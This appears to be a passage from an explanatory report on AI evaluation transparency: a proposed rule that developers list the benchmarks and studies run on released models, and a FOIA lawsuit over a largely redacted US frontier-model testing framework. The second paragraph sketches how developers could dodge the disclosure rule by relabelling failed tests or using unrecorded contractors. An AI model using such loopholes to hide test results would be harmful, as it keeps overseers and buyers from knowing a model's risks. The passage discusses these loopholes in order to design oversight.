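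A rule requiring developers to list every test would need to define a test, because engineers run huge numbers of quick checks while they train a model and nobody would benefit from a list of them all. The rule could cover every named benchmark and every expert or human study that the developer ran on the released version or a near-final one. If the rule left out near-final versions, a developer could test a candidate privately, see a bad result and skip the test on the final model. For each entry, the developer would give the version and date of the test and either the score or a reason for withholding it.

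A developer could evade such a rule by describing a failed test as a quick check, or by testing through a contractor and keeping no record. An inspector with access to the company's computing logs could catch some of this by comparing them with the list. The list would still help honest developers show that they had nothing to hide on the tests their critics ask about. A stricter NIST profile could provide a standard format for the list.

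### The US government's unpublished testing framework

The US federal government has a framework for deciding which frontier models developers can release, but has kept nearly all of it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and learned little beyond the names of two officials involved: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

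The government has the same reasons as developers to keep test questions about weapons or hacking secret. Those reasons don't apply to the list of risks the framework covers, the type of evidence developers have to supply, or how officials decide. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria make corruption more likely, along with mistakes that outsiders could have caught. She represents one side, but her point about mistakes applies to any evaluation, because nobody can find a gap in coverage without knowing what the tests covered.

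For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't treat federal review as evidence that a model is suitable for a particular job. The review may have been thorough, but the public can't tell which abilities, languages or risks it covered. In September, Protect Democracy expected to agree soon with the government on a schedule for releasing more of the documents.
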